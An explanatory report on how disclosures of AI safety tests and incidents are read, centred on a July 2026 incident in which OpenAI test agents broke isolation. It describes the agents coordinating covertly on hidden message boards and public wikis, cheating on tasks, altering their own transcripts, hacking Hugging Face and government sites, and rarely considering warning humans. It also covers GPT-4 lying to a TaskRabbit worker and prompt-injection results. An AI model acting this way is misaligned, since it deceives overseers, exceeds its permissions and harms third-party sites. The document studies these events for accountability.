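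Her article also quotes Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, who argued that the people who need this information are specialists like him who track the technology. On that view, keeping experts informed is worth a few bad headlines. Goldman wanted the public to have the context too, but admitted that nobody seemed to have worked out how to disclose everything and also help the public understand it.

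The incentive still matters now that disclosure laws exist. California's required summaries cover only catastrophic risk, and a company could argue that a blackmail test in a fictional office falls outside that category. Disclosure of such results may still depend on whether the company is willing to be embarrassed.

### GPT-4 and the TaskRabbit worker

A similar story had spread two years earlier. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it described a test involving a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. GPT-4 messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, and asked for help with the puzzle. The worker asked, half-jokingly, whether it was a robot. The testers had prompted the model to reason out loud, and it wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It then told the worker it had a vision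 impairment, and the worker helped.

Many people retold this as the story of an AI that decided by itself to hire and trick a human. The testers, from the Alignment Research Center (whose evaluation team later became METR), published fuller details that made the model look much less independent. GPT-4 could not browse the web, so a researcher operated the browser for it. The researcher had also suggested using TaskRabbit.

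The model really had written the lie, but these details weakened the claim that it could organise such a scheme without help. People misread the story partly because OpenAI's short account had left out the researcher's role. Until the testers published more, an expert was little more likely than a layperson to know how much the model had done alone.

### When experts cannot tell either

In 2025 Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs a website that tracks AI companies' safety practices, reviewed OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic's reports on their tests for dangerous capabilities. He concluded that the reports mostly did not support the companies' claims that their models were safe. Even where the companies published results, they usually did not explain how they got from those results to their conclusions.

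His biology example concerns OpenAI's o3 model. OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp of" giving novices meaningful help to create known biological threats. Giving that help would have put them in its "high" risk category, so OpenAI was claiming that o3 was close to that category but still below it.

OpenAI published results from four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. On the first, o3 did so well that the company said the test was "reaching saturation", meaning that it was becoming too easy to show differences between strong models. On the other three, o3 matched or substantially outperformed human experts. Stein-Perlman argued that these results seemed to suggest that o3 had the dangerous capability, and certainly didn't rule it out.

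OpenAI may have had a good reason for concluding "not yet", since a model can beat experts on written questions and still be unable to guide a beginner through laboratory work. But OpenAI did not say that it relied on this distinction, or what result would have changed its mind. A biologist would therefore be no better able than a citizen to tell why OpenAI reached its conclusion, even though she would understand the tests far better.

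Stein-Perlman found similar gaps elsewhere. Google DeepMind reported six multiple-choice tests for Gemini 2.5 Pro without comparing the results to human scores. Anthropic wrote that its Claude Sonnet 4 model was below the company's thresholds of concern for biological weapons, but mostly did not explain what the thresholds meant.

He also argued that the companies underestimated what their models could do, because they did not try hard enough to get the best performance from them. Google DeepMind, for example, first reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research skills, then recalculated it to allow several attempts and got about 0.72. When outside researchers repeated some of Meta's hacking tests with better methods, the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%. Stein-Perlman admitted that he had cherry-picked such examples, since outsiders could not see enough to check systematically.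 The examples therefore show that the problem can be large, but not how common it is.

Missing context made the model in the blackmail test look more dangerous than the evidence warranted. A gap in a biology report can make a model look too safe, if readers accept the company's claim that it is safe when the results suggest otherwise. That error is harder for the public to notice, because a model staying below a threshold is not very newsworthy.

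Stein-Perlman wanted companies to explain how they interpret their results and what would change their minds, and he thought this should be easy. Companies have good reason to keep some biology test questions secret, because the questions or answers might help someone build a weapon, but that is a weak reason not to explain a threshold. A developer could say "we would treat the model as high-risk if novices using it completed twice as many steps as novices using a search engine" without revealing the steps.

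### Results before and after safeguards

Published results also often omit whether the model was tested with or without its safeguards. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and often add separate software to block them. In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue that companies should report test results from both before and after they add such safeguards. Tests done before show what the model could do if someone stole it or got around its safeguards, while tests done after show how well the safeguards work.

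Readers can't interpret a reassuring number without knowing both what the model is capable of and how well its safeguards work. Suppose a company reports that its model gave useful help with only 2% of requests about chemical weapons. The model might be able to help with far more of them but refuse, or it might lack the knowledge to help. In the first case, a new way around the refusals could suddenly make the model dangerous. In the second, the low figure would be little evidence that the same safeguards would work on a more capable successor.

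Bowen and colleagues of the research organisation FAR.AI showed this with four models. They first asked each model chemistry questions that tested potentially dangerous knowledge but were harmless enough not to trigger its safeguards. They then rewrote the questions as realistic requests from someone trying to build a chemical weapon, and counted how often each model complied.

| Model | Chemistry questions answered correctly | Dangerous requests complied with |
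|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | Below 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Below 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Below 15% |

GPT-4o and o1 look equally risky if a reader sees only their scores on the chemistry questions. If the reader sees only how often each model complied with requests for chemistry knowledge, o1 looks much like Gemini 1.5 Pro, even though o1 scored far higher on the questions and would be more dangerous if its safeguards failed. A reader needs both results to see that GPT-4o stands out, because it scored as well as o1 but complied half the time.

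The exercise was a demonstration and not a full safety assessment. Bowen and colleagues had no access to the models without safeguards, so they used the chemistry questions as a substitute for testing those versions. They also chose their cut-offs for high knowledge and high compliance arbitrarily.

They found that most developers reported only one kind of test, either with safeguards or without them. OpenAI reported both for o1. Anthropic tested "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 but didn't clearly define the term or report results with safeguards. Google reported only results with safeguards for Gemini 1.5. Meta said only that it had not detected Llama 3.1 giving meaningful help to malicious actors, and DeepSeek reported no safety evaluation for R1.

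Some of the reports were already improving. In the Claude Opus 4 card, published two months before the FAR.AI article, Anthropic reported resistance to prompt injection both with and without safeguards. In these attacks, someone hides instructions in a web page or pop-up to make an agent depart from what its user asked. With safeguards, Claude Opus 4 resisted 89% of attacks and the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 resisted 88%, so the new model seems marginally safer. Without safeguards, Opus 4 resisted 71% and Sonnet 3.7 resisted 74%. The new model was slightly easier to fool, and the safeguards made up the difference.

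Anthropic was less exact about harmful coding requests. It gave each model's score without safeguards, but said only that the safeguards raised the scores of the two new models to "close to 100%". Giving both figures is an improvement and takes little extra work once a company has run the tests, but it doesn't answer Stein-Perlman's objection. Readers also need to know how many failures the company would consider too many, and proposals for standard reporting formats are meant to make such details routine.

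### "3 considered warning humans"

Simplification can also lead to misreading when the writer is careful and wants the public to understand. *The Hugging Face Incident*, a website that explains the July 2026 attack to a general audience, opens with a series of large figures: of the thousands of agents that OpenAI was testing, 1,200 broke out and started coordinating, and 700 hacked into Hugging Face. The next lines are "3 considered warning humans" and "0 did".

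The first of these rests on three published quotations in which agents asked themselves whether to warn someone. The underlying investigation, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), used an AI model to search about 1,300 transcripts for agents trying to alert humans. It found three to six examples, and in all of them the agent briefly considered a warning but did not act.

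Three is therefore the low end of a range. Even without that range, the count would be unreliable, because the investigators could publish only a limited number of quotations and an agent might have considered a warning without writing the thought down.

The "0" means that the investigators looked for a warning and found none. This is strong evidence that warnings were at most very rare, because the transcripts covered a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board they used to coordinate. But the rest was missing, and the investigators cautioned that they had probably not caught all the errors made by the AI models doing the analysis. "None that we know of" would be more accurate than "0".

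The website prints these qualifications beside the figures: it has three quotations, and METR looked for attempts to warn humans and found none. Someone who reads the whole page gets a fair account. However, the site's short description for link previews on social media includes "3 considered warning humans. 0 did." without the qualifications. Someone who sees only the preview is in much the same position as someone who saw only a headline about Claude.

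The fuller version can be short and non-technical. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* reported in one sentence that a search had found three to six agents briefly considering a warning, and that none had acted. But the article also said the agents had a "near-total aversion" to alerting a human, which goes beyond the evidence. "Aversion" implies reluctance, but the search results are equally consistent with most of the agents never having thought of warning anyone.

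## What did experts need in order to read the raw logs of the Hugging Face incident?

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It meant its agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. Around 700 of those then broke into Hugging Face.

OpenAI then let three outsiders study the agents' records: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another nonprofit. Much of their 91-page report, published on 26 August, explains how they read the records and what went wrong as they did, so it shows fairly precisely what experts need to make sense of raw data on this scale.

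### Too much to read

Wijk and colleagues worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits. They had about 1,300 transcripts, with chains of thought, and 1.2 million entries from the improvised message board the agents used. Most entries were fragments of files that agents had split up to send. Once the team pieced these together, over 70,000 messages and files remained. Nine OpenAI researchers answered questions, and OpenAI provided about $400,000 in credits for running its models.

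Most of the transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens. At a conservative one million tokens each, they would total 1.3 billion tokens, or about 975 million words. One person reading 250 words a minute would need 65,000 hours to read them, or about 32 years of full-time work. If the three investigators had read for twelve hours on each of the six days, together they would have finished about four transcripts.

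The message board was far shorter. It held roughly 63,000 messages, not counting files. If OpenAI published them, a determined citizen reading one every ten seconds could finish in about 175 hours, or a little over a month of office work, but would not understand much. Wijk and colleagues found the messages hard to interpret without knowing what the agents were doing when they wrote and read them, and only the transcripts recorded that.

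### Private words and false beliefs

The agents wrote in a kind of English but gave some words their own meanings. They called an agent "poisoned" if it had seen the answer to its task by cheating, because they thought this would disqualify it. One message on the board includes "thanks_D_takeover" and "I_HOLD_writes". The investigators worked out that the sender was thanking its teammate D for replacing a shared file that had disappeared while the sender was unresponsive. Even with that explanation, a reader can't be sure whether "I_HOLD_writes" means that the sender was taking back control of the file or holding off from changing it.

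Wijk said in a New York Times report, carried by The Indian Express, that code words like these often confused the AI models that helped with the analysis. He said the researchers felt conversational in the agents' language by the end. They still couldn't understand some phrases. For example, they quote a message in which one agent asks another to explore a way to "bind forge" to something, and say in a footnote that they don't know what this means.

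They also misread "PHASEONE" at first, taking it for a phase in one of the agents' large joint projects, as most English speakers probably would. On their third visit they learned that it was a name. The agent that started the message board had named itself PHASEONE10841 after its task, and a later agent with the same task took a similar name and became its successor. "PHASEONE" usually meant the successor, which sent other agents hundreds of assignments. Wijk and colleagues estimate that the successor sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board during its active periods. Of 30 agents they chose at random, nine had at some point received work that originated with it.

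The mistake therefore affected how the three experts understood the agents' organisation. If "PHASEONE" is a stage in a project, the agents seem to have been following a shared plan, but if it is a name, one agent was directing many of the others. The experts misread it on their first two visits. By the third visit, they had many more transcripts, which let them trace almost any message to its author.

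Readers could also be misled by the agents' shared belief that the software marking their test would check how they had obtained their answers and fail any agent that had cheated. The agents discussed this at length, and much of their behaviour makes sense only in light of it. But as Wijk and colleagues understand it, OpenAI had never set up such a check. Someone who had only the transcripts could easily have believed the agents, because the transcripts did not show how OpenAI had configured the test.

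### Missing times and altered records

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each agent but no times for its individual actions. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct the missing times with the time and computing power available. The investigators therefore could not tell which of two agents had an idea first. They searched for moments when an agent happened to see the time, for example by checking the date on its computer, and used those moments to estimate when the actions in between took place.

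Wijk and colleagues checked this method by hiding known times and estimating them from the neighbouring ones. Across about 139,000 cases, half the estimates were within about 12 seconds of the true time and 99.8% were within five minutes. The worst was off by about nine hours. They warn that the test over-represented parts of the record with many known times, so errors elsewhere may be larger. OpenAI also gave them the exact times of 20 actions, and their estimates were within a few minutes of those times.

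Most of the transcripts also had small gaps. Some stopped too early, and others had lost a stretch of activity when the agent's computing environment reset. More unusually, some agents had altered the record of their own actions. The investigators found clear evidence of this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. The alterations they found were small tests and easy to spot. In one transcript, a command that should have produced "REAL" appears to produce "SPOOFTEST".

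However, the team's first search for deception had missed all of these alterations, and a later search missed several. Wijk and colleagues could not rule out subtler alterations, which might leave no visible sign. OpenAI attested that nobody at the company had redacted the transcripts, and the team saw no sign of redaction. The transcripts were therefore raw data in the usual sense, but parts of them were false records of what had happened.

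### How much was missing?

The investigators also needed to know what share of the agents' activity they were seeing. OpenAI first gave them about 80 transcripts and then about 200 more, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face. To check how complete this set was, the investigators picked 100 random messages from the board and tried to trace each to the agent that wrote it. Fifteen concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could trace only three of those.

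OpenAI searched more thoroughly and traced six of the fifteen. It then repeated the exercise with about 300 messages about the attack and concluded that the set contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity. For the third visit, it supplied 1,196 transcripts, which it had selected with a simple text search for agents that had used the main board. The team already had some of them.

The team then repeated its test with a new sample of 100 messages. An AI model found the exact action behind 93 of them and the likely author of about six more. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board, and that the transcripts captured a bit over 90% of it. With a sample of 100, the true share of messages the model can trace to an exact action could plausibly be between 86% and 97%, but it could hardly be as low as 30%.

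Anyone who understands an opinion poll could follow this method without knowing anything about hacking. But it requires a second record to compare with the first, and it helps only if the company then supplies what is missing.

| Visit | Transcripts | What the team knew by the end |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, then about 285 | Too little for confident conclusions, partly because it was unsure how OpenAI had chosen the records |
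| 5–6 August | About 285 | The main kinds of message and approximate times, but not how sophisticated the coordination was |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | Who wrote most messages, what "PHASEONE" meant, and that agents had altered some transcripts |

The team wrote a draft after each visit, and its understanding kept changing. Cotra said some big concepts, such as the complex way the agents organised themselves, became clear only on the last day.

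### AI models as readers

The investigators could not read all the transcripts, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, do most of the reading. It searched the whole set twelve times, each time for one kind of behaviour, such as deceiving humans or helping other agents. It listed the relevant passages, explained each one and rated its importance from 1 to 5. Another copy of the model then read the highest-rated passages and some random ones, and wrote up its conclusions. The investigators read many messages and parts of many transcripts themselves, but a model had usually picked out those parts.

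By the third visit, OpenAI let the team's models process up to 400 million tokens a minute. At that rate, they could in principle have processed 1.3 billion tokens in just over three minutes.

But the models produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was often hard to understand and did not always highlight the most important findings. The investigators write that they did not have time to read or use much of the analysis from several of the twelve searches, including those on the agents' joint projects and team structures.

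The models also made mistakes that the team was slow to catch. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. In the search for agents that had considered alerting humans, a model reported ten cases, but at least four were false alarms.

Some results depended on how strictly the model applied a definition. One search suggested that at least 20% of the agents were clearly interested in tampering with their transcripts. Earlier estimates were around 50%, but they used looser criteria and counted some other kinds of tampering. A journalist could quote either figure accurately and leave readers with very different impressions.

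The final report can also mislead readers in this way. In one table, Wijk and colleagues count 351 messages of a particular type. About forty pages later, in an appendix on page 87, they explain that they expect most of these to be false positives. A lay reader could understand that warning but would have to read that far to find it.

A more worrying problem was that GPT-5.6 Sol tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about. In one episode, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project, with a harmless-sounding description. The model that wrote up the episode did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the team asked for a second review, the reviewing model wrote that the first might have overstated the problem because the other agents on the message board had approved the change, although their approval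 did not make it any less malicious.

Wijk told the New York Times that the AI analysis's main fault was being "very credulous". He and his co-authors worry that it made the agents look too innocent, or their teamwork too impressive. Such errors may remain in the published report, because several of its anecdotes rest on AI summaries that the team could not fully check against the transcripts.

The investigators also had to consider whether the model was lying to them. About 5% of the agents in the attack also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, and they had cooperated with other agents in activity they knew was unwanted. Wijk and colleagues noticed no lies in the analysis but are not confident they would have detected them. A second opinion from another developer's model might have helped, but OpenAI would have had to let a competitor's model read its confidential records.

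Greenblatt jokingly called the exercise a "slop-vestigation", though it is hard to see what else the team could have done in six days. Wijk and colleagues believe that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the models' errors, but the work would have taken decades. They say they are less confident in their findings than they would be about a simpler incident that people could investigate by hand.

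### OpenAI's terms

OpenAI (2026) announced the investigation on 29 July and said that the team would publish the terms of its engagement. The two sides agreed on seven questions, covering which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, whether they collaborated, whether they concealed their actions, and, at OpenAI's request, whether the nature of the test had contributed to their behaviour.

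OpenAI also set the date range, 26 June to 13 July. It told the investigators that a model first gained administrator access to one of its internal systems on 26 June, and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face was on 13 July. Almost all the transcripts came from 7 July or later. The team therefore did not study the unauthorised message boards that agents had used since May, or the agents' further break-in to OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The edits to the German wiki, which Willison dates to between 24 May and 2 July, also came before almost all of these transcripts.

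The agreement excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its plans to prevent a repeat. Shortly before the investigation began, METR had called for independent researchers to conduct or review investigations of serious incidents, The Decoder reported. Three of the topics METR said they should cover fell outside the agreement: whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour.

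The team could read the logs only in OpenAI's offices. It could request records but not search OpenAI's systems for them. It also could not run the internal research model behind about 95% of the agents, a model OpenAI had made unavailable even to its own researchers. The team therefore could not test whether the model would behave differently under different instructions.

OpenAI could also redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. The team's private report to OpenAI contained over 100 verbatim excerpts from the agents' chains of thought, but OpenAI limited the published version to thirty, citing intellectual property. The team paraphrased others, and used special brackets to mark the paraphrases and any parts whose meaning it was unsure of.

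Paraphrasing loses some of the tone. In one verbatim excerpt, an agent that has just found the message board writes "OH MY GOD!", while one paraphrase gives the agent's reaction to a successful test only as "[Excitement]". The team says on the first page that OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. This is useful, but readers have to trust the team's judgement of what was important.

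METR took no payment beyond the credits. But Wijk and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that its work depends on good relationships with AI companies, and that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. They write that these considerations "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction. They also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to feedback from OpenAI, though they stand by their substantive claims.

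The footnote does not identify the judgement calls. Concern for the relationship is more likely to have softened a description than changed a count, because a false count would be much harder to defend if the records came out. Readers therefore have more reason to trust the report's counts than its descriptions, including its praise for OpenAI.

### OpenAI's own report

OpenAI published a 38-page report on the same day. It covers the incident in less depth, but its account starts in May and includes the company's response, which the outside team had no mandate to examine.

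According to this account, a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. Staff traced the activity to a hacking test in which agents were using an improvised message board, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. After another alert on 5 July, staff found that agents had seriously compromised an internal system and took it offline. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, and the next day the agents began the activity that led to the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand how significant the agents' messages were.

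OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported more bluntly that OpenAI had missed and failed to act on several warning signs. The dates in OpenAI's report support Axios' account, since staff had seen the message board eleven days before the new activity began. A citizen without technical training could work this out once she had found the relevant pages of the report.

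The outside team's reading of the transcripts also changed the likely explanation of the attack. In July, The Decoder summarised OpenAI's first account as agents breaking into Hugging Face to steal solutions to their test. OpenAI's August report still says that agents thought Hugging Face might hold solutions. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had already worked out how to produce the answers, and that most of those attacking Hugging Face were mainly trying to learn how the test was marked. This conclusion relies on chains of thought, which can mislead, but it fits with the agents already being able to produce the answers.

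The two reports came from different organisations, but they are not independent. OpenAI supplied the outside team's data and answered its questions, and it used the team's findings in its own report. The outside team did not see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims. OpenAI brought in advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings, but they were working for OpenAI. When the reports came out, the public therefore had to rely almost entirely on OpenAI's own account of how it had handled the warnings.

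### Was this an independent investigation?

Buck Shlegeris, chief executive of Redwood Research, where Greenblatt is chief scientist, said the investigation covered only a small part of what happened, "and arguably not even the most important parts". He thought the agents' break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure probably mattered more for judging how severe the incident was and whether OpenAI was fixing the problem.

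Accounts of that break-in differ. The New York Times reported that agents had obtained keys and credentials that exposed some of OpenAI's internal data to the public internet. OpenAI writes that they potentially exposed a limited part of its internal infrastructure. An outside investigator could have resolved this sort of discrepancy by reading the logs, but this one concerned events after 13 July.

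Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI employee who is now chief scientist at the policy research group AI Now Institute, objected to the secrecy. She pointed out that outsiders get access to nuclear and aircraft systems, even though the makers of those systems also care about their intellectual property. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who leads the AI Futures Project, complained that a corner shop needs more safety paperwork to sell a hot sandwich than OpenAI needs to run thousands of agents.

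Common Dreams quoted two experts, Arnold and Llerena, who said that, as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the incident had done so "at OpenAI's discretion and with its consent". They wanted a federal body that could compel companies to provide documents and testimony.

A spokesperson for OpenAI replied that the company had invited the researchers into its offices and supported publishing their report. The spokesperson called the collaboration an important precedent and said OpenAI would use what it had learned to support future investigations better. Wijk and colleagues also defended the arrangement and called it an excellent precedent. They wrote that OpenAI had brought them in while its own inquiry was still under way, answered their questions openly and shared more data when they asked.

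The best evidence for this defence is that OpenAI invited the team back for a third visit. After the first visit, the team had offered to proceed with the records it already had, as long as it could describe their limitations. OpenAI accepted, saying it would need substantial extra time to assemble everything the team had requested. But when the team warned in its second draft that important events might be missing, OpenAI collected a much fuller set of transcripts. If OpenAI had wanted to keep the findings mild, it could have declined to provide these records, which revealed the altered transcripts and the full extent of the coordination.

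The critics can point to the same decision. Without it, the outside report would have rested on about 30% of the relevant activity, and its authors would still have thought that "PHASEONE" was a phase. They would have warned readers that records were missing, but no one outside OpenAI could have obtained those records without the company's agreement.

These limits also matter for Cotra's claim that a careful reader's interpretation of the incident is about as good as her own. She has a point about the incident's implications for the future, since she too relied on AI summaries of transcripts she had not read in full. But she could go back to the transcript when a summary seemed wrong, as the team did with the stolen credentials. A reader who doubts a passage in the published report can check it only against the excerpts that its authors chose and OpenAI allowed.

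## What can outsiders find in traces that anyone may read?

Wijk and colleagues could read the Hugging Face transcripts only because OpenAI let them into its offices. But OpenAI's agents had also left messages and records of their visits on public websites, which other investigators could read without OpenAI's permission. In September and October 2026, several groups searched for these traces and published what they found.

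### About 18,000 posts on a German wiki

DSE wiki is a 25-year-old German-language site that had received only 20 edits in the previous decade. On 4 September, a small team led by Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd reported on its own website, collusion.wiki, that AI agents had been using DSE wiki as a message board. The team found about 18,000 posts, most of them on that wiki, under more than 3,700 names. Around 13,000 came in one week of June, more than one a minute.

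The team's best guess is that OpenAI had given the agents a timed exercise in looking up facts on the web, such as how common tobacco use was in the United States in 1990. An agent usually had to answer five questions in turn, sometimes with only about a minute for each of the later ones. OpenAI had meant the agents only to read websites, but they found a way to write on them and used the wiki to ask each other for answers and pool their results. Many had the same questions, so one agent's answer could help another cheat.

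The team released the posts as a browsable copy and a downloadable file. It used the wiki's edit history to restore pages that an administrator had deleted, though it could not recover a few of them. It tried to remove all personal information, and left out the wiki's human users except for moderators deleting the agents' pages. It also invited others to write up their analyses.

A citizen who spent ten seconds on each post could read the collection in about 50 hours. She would not understand some pages, such as those where agents stored compressed data from a US education database. She could understand many of the requests for answers, but not why the agents made them. The agents' chains of thought remained inside OpenAI, and the team said these would probably give much more evidence of motives and strategy. The team could not even tell whether the exercise was part of a model's training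 or a test.

It also had to work out whose agents they were. Many had names such as "OpenAIResearcher", but anyone can pick a name. About 98.5% of the edits on DSE wiki came from Microsoft's cloud service, which OpenAI and many other companies use. A stronger clue is that OpenAI's web-reading tool usually fetched the same pages within minutes of an edit. From 21 June, visitors at internet addresses registered to OpenAI read the pages at what looked like a human pace, and the next day the agents almost entirely stopped posting. No single clue is conclusive, but together they are hard to explain unless the agents were OpenAI's. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board* (Nolan, 2026) reported that OpenAI soon acknowledged the agents were its own.

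The visits suggest that OpenAI's staff knew about the wiki nearly eleven weeks before the public did. *Nobody's monitoring caught OpenAI's German wiki breakout* (Stan, 2026) credits two outsiders with finding the posts by searching the web, but notes that OpenAI already knew and had not disclosed it. Neither of the August reports on the Hugging Face attack explicitly mentions the wiki.

### How many other sites?

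Once the data was public, other people found more sites. Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent German AI researcher, had his own AI agent search the web for the odd names and phrases in the data. Within hours he was sharing sites that Von Arx's team had not mentioned, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). He belonged to the Swarmchasers, a volunteer group that soon had a list of at least 14 sites.

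Reuters' *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms* compared the findings of six investigators or groups. Three had posted their results on social media, and three shared them privately with Reuters. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a California nonprofit, counted 18 previously undisclosed sites, Von Arx's group counted 23, and the software developer Kenneth DeGraff counted at least ten. Most of the six identified the same core of wikis, text-storage sites and link-shortening services run by two universities.

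Their methods were mostly simple in principle. They searched other sites for text that matched the German wiki's exactly and dated from around the same time. They also looked for the same or similar usernames, and for messages about the same obscure questions, such as how common cancer is in Iowa. In some cases they traced the activity to Microsoft's cloud.

Two strangers are very unlikely to type the same long string of characters, so an identical string is strong evidence of a connection. A similar username is much weaker evidence. An investigator who accepts usernames alone will count more sites than one who insists on identical text, so their totals could differ even if neither made a mistake.

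Reuters could not verify each claim, but everyone it spoke to agreed that the total was above ten. Axios reported that much of the volunteers' list lacked independent confirmation and nobody had yet traced most of the posts on the new sites to a particular company. OpenAI did not tell Reuters how many sites its agents had used, and said only that it had found nothing else as severe or as large as the Hugging Face attack.

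### Requests to government websites

Some online services automatically keep a public record of how people use them. Cable, Chiu and colleagues, from the nonprofit research lab Transluce and several other organisations, studied the records of one such service, which checks web links for security threats. They reported their findings on 23 September 2026 in *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*. They collected and released about 30,000 scans that AI agents might have requested, and marked which evidence they trusted more.

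Cable and colleagues found that agents had tried to hack three providers of public data: the University of New Mexico's digital library, the website Data USA and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. The agents' tasks apparently had nothing to do with hacking. The agents seem to have been looking up facts and to have tried hacking when ordinary requests failed. Cable and colleagues linked the attempts on Data USA and the Australian institute, but not those on the library, to the agents on the German wiki because the targets, tactics and timing matched. They also traced similar activity back to at least 6 March and, with less confidence, to November 2025.

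On the day Cable's team published its findings, Australia's prime minister announced that OpenAI's agents had got into several government websites. According to Mint, the government said an agent had reached non-public files on a Medicare statistics portal, which held no individual medical records. OpenAI had notified the agency responsible on 10 September. A week after the announcement, Cable's team had still found no case in its public data of an agent obtaining non-public information. Outsiders therefore apparently could not have established the most serious of these incidents from the traces they had.

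*AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026), the group's second report, described two more failed hacking attempts. One was on a US Department of Education website. A Portuguese web archive had recorded more than 200,000 requests to the site on 17 June, and the researchers used code numbers in the requests to work out what the agents were looking for. The numbers stood for a school year, race-based bullying and four southern states. Together they matched a question in DeepSearchQA, Google's test of how well AI models find information. To answer it, a model must find which of the four states had the most school counsellors per student reported as a victim of racial harassment or bullying.

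A patient citizen could repeat that check with the published data. The check identifies the exercise but not the company, because anyone can use Google's test. More than 10,000 of the requests also carried a tag beginning with "oai", which suggests OpenAI, although someone else could have typed it.

The other attempt targeted Library and Archives Canada, where agents were apparently looking for divorce records from 1905 to 1911. Of 899 requests, 13 contained attacks. The tactics resembled those of OpenAI's agents, but Cable and colleagues did not confidently attribute the attacks to OpenAI.

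Hale (2026), in *OpenAI agents allegedly scanned a UN data hub over 16,000 times*, reported another alleged target on 28 September. Three days later, Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues (2026), in *Rogue Agents Investigation*, published what their digital-forensics company, Asymmetric Security, had learned in 48 hours from public data alone. They found that agents had got into test versions of websites that were not meant for the public and probed many other sites. Smalley (2026), in *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites*, puts the total at 55, including the sites of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Mayo Clinic, a hospital group.

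Most of the data the agents collected was public. But some records had disappeared or were inaccessible, so Majid and colleagues could not rule out that agents had also obtained sensitive data. Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI agents hid hacking traces on government sites* reports that the company also could not establish whether the agents had hidden their activity on purpose or had just used the tools their restrictions left them.

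OpenAI and the affected organisations confirmed only some of these findings, as CNN's *Rogue OpenAI agents targeted three separate US government websites*, The Indian Express' *US govt sites as targets, evading CAPTCHAs* and Bot Mutiny's *AI Agents Probed US Education Department and Canadian Archive Sites, Researchers Say* (2026) reported.

| Activity | Response | Still unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| US Census Bureau and the financial regulator, the SEC | OpenAI said its agents got public Census data with login details they had found online, and reposted public SEC data | How many other agencies' sites its agents probed |
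| US Education Department | The department found no effect on its website or databases | OpenAI was still investigating in late September |
| Library and Archives Canada | Officials found no sign of compromise | Which company ran the agents |
| The 55 sites on Asymmetric's list | The SEC said agents reached no private information; the CDC and Mayo Clinic did not comment | Whether agents got sensitive data elsewhere, and whether they hid their tracks deliberately |

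### Who were the outsiders?

OpenAI could not choose which records these investigators saw, limit the dates covered or redact the findings. Nearly all of the investigators had some expertise, however, so their success does not show that expertise was unnecessary. ICT Business' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub* describes Von Arx as the chief executive of Nightingale, her research group, and Byrd as an AI researcher and former quantitative trader. Their co-author Thomas Larsen had co-written AI 2027, a widely read forecast of how AI might develop. Asymmetric's founders came from organisations such as CrowdStrike and Stanford University.

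Some owners of the affected sites were closer to ordinary citizens, but most had little public role. A Massachusetts high-school teacher had set up a chemistry wiki in 2008, and agents made nearly 30 edits to it. The teacher did not answer Reuters' messages. Helmut Leitner, a retired software developer who hosts six of the wikis, told Reuters that OpenAI had not contacted him and that DSE wiki's operator had spent hours cleaning up after the agents.

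An administrator had been deleting the agents' pages while the agents were still posting, so at least one person outside OpenAI had seen the posts long before September. But deleting strange posts is much easier than realising that they come from a leading AI company's agents. Leitner thought that responsibility lay with "the people and organizations behind it" and not with the machine, a judgement that requires no technical training.

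The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, investigated its own sites and reported the results in *OpenAI “rogue” agent activities found on Wikimedia projects* (2026). It found edits by agents that it believed were OpenAI's, almost all of them tests in areas that general readers don't see. It also found failed attempts to exploit a note-taking tool, and millions of automated requests. According to Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*, the foundation published the edits as a data file.

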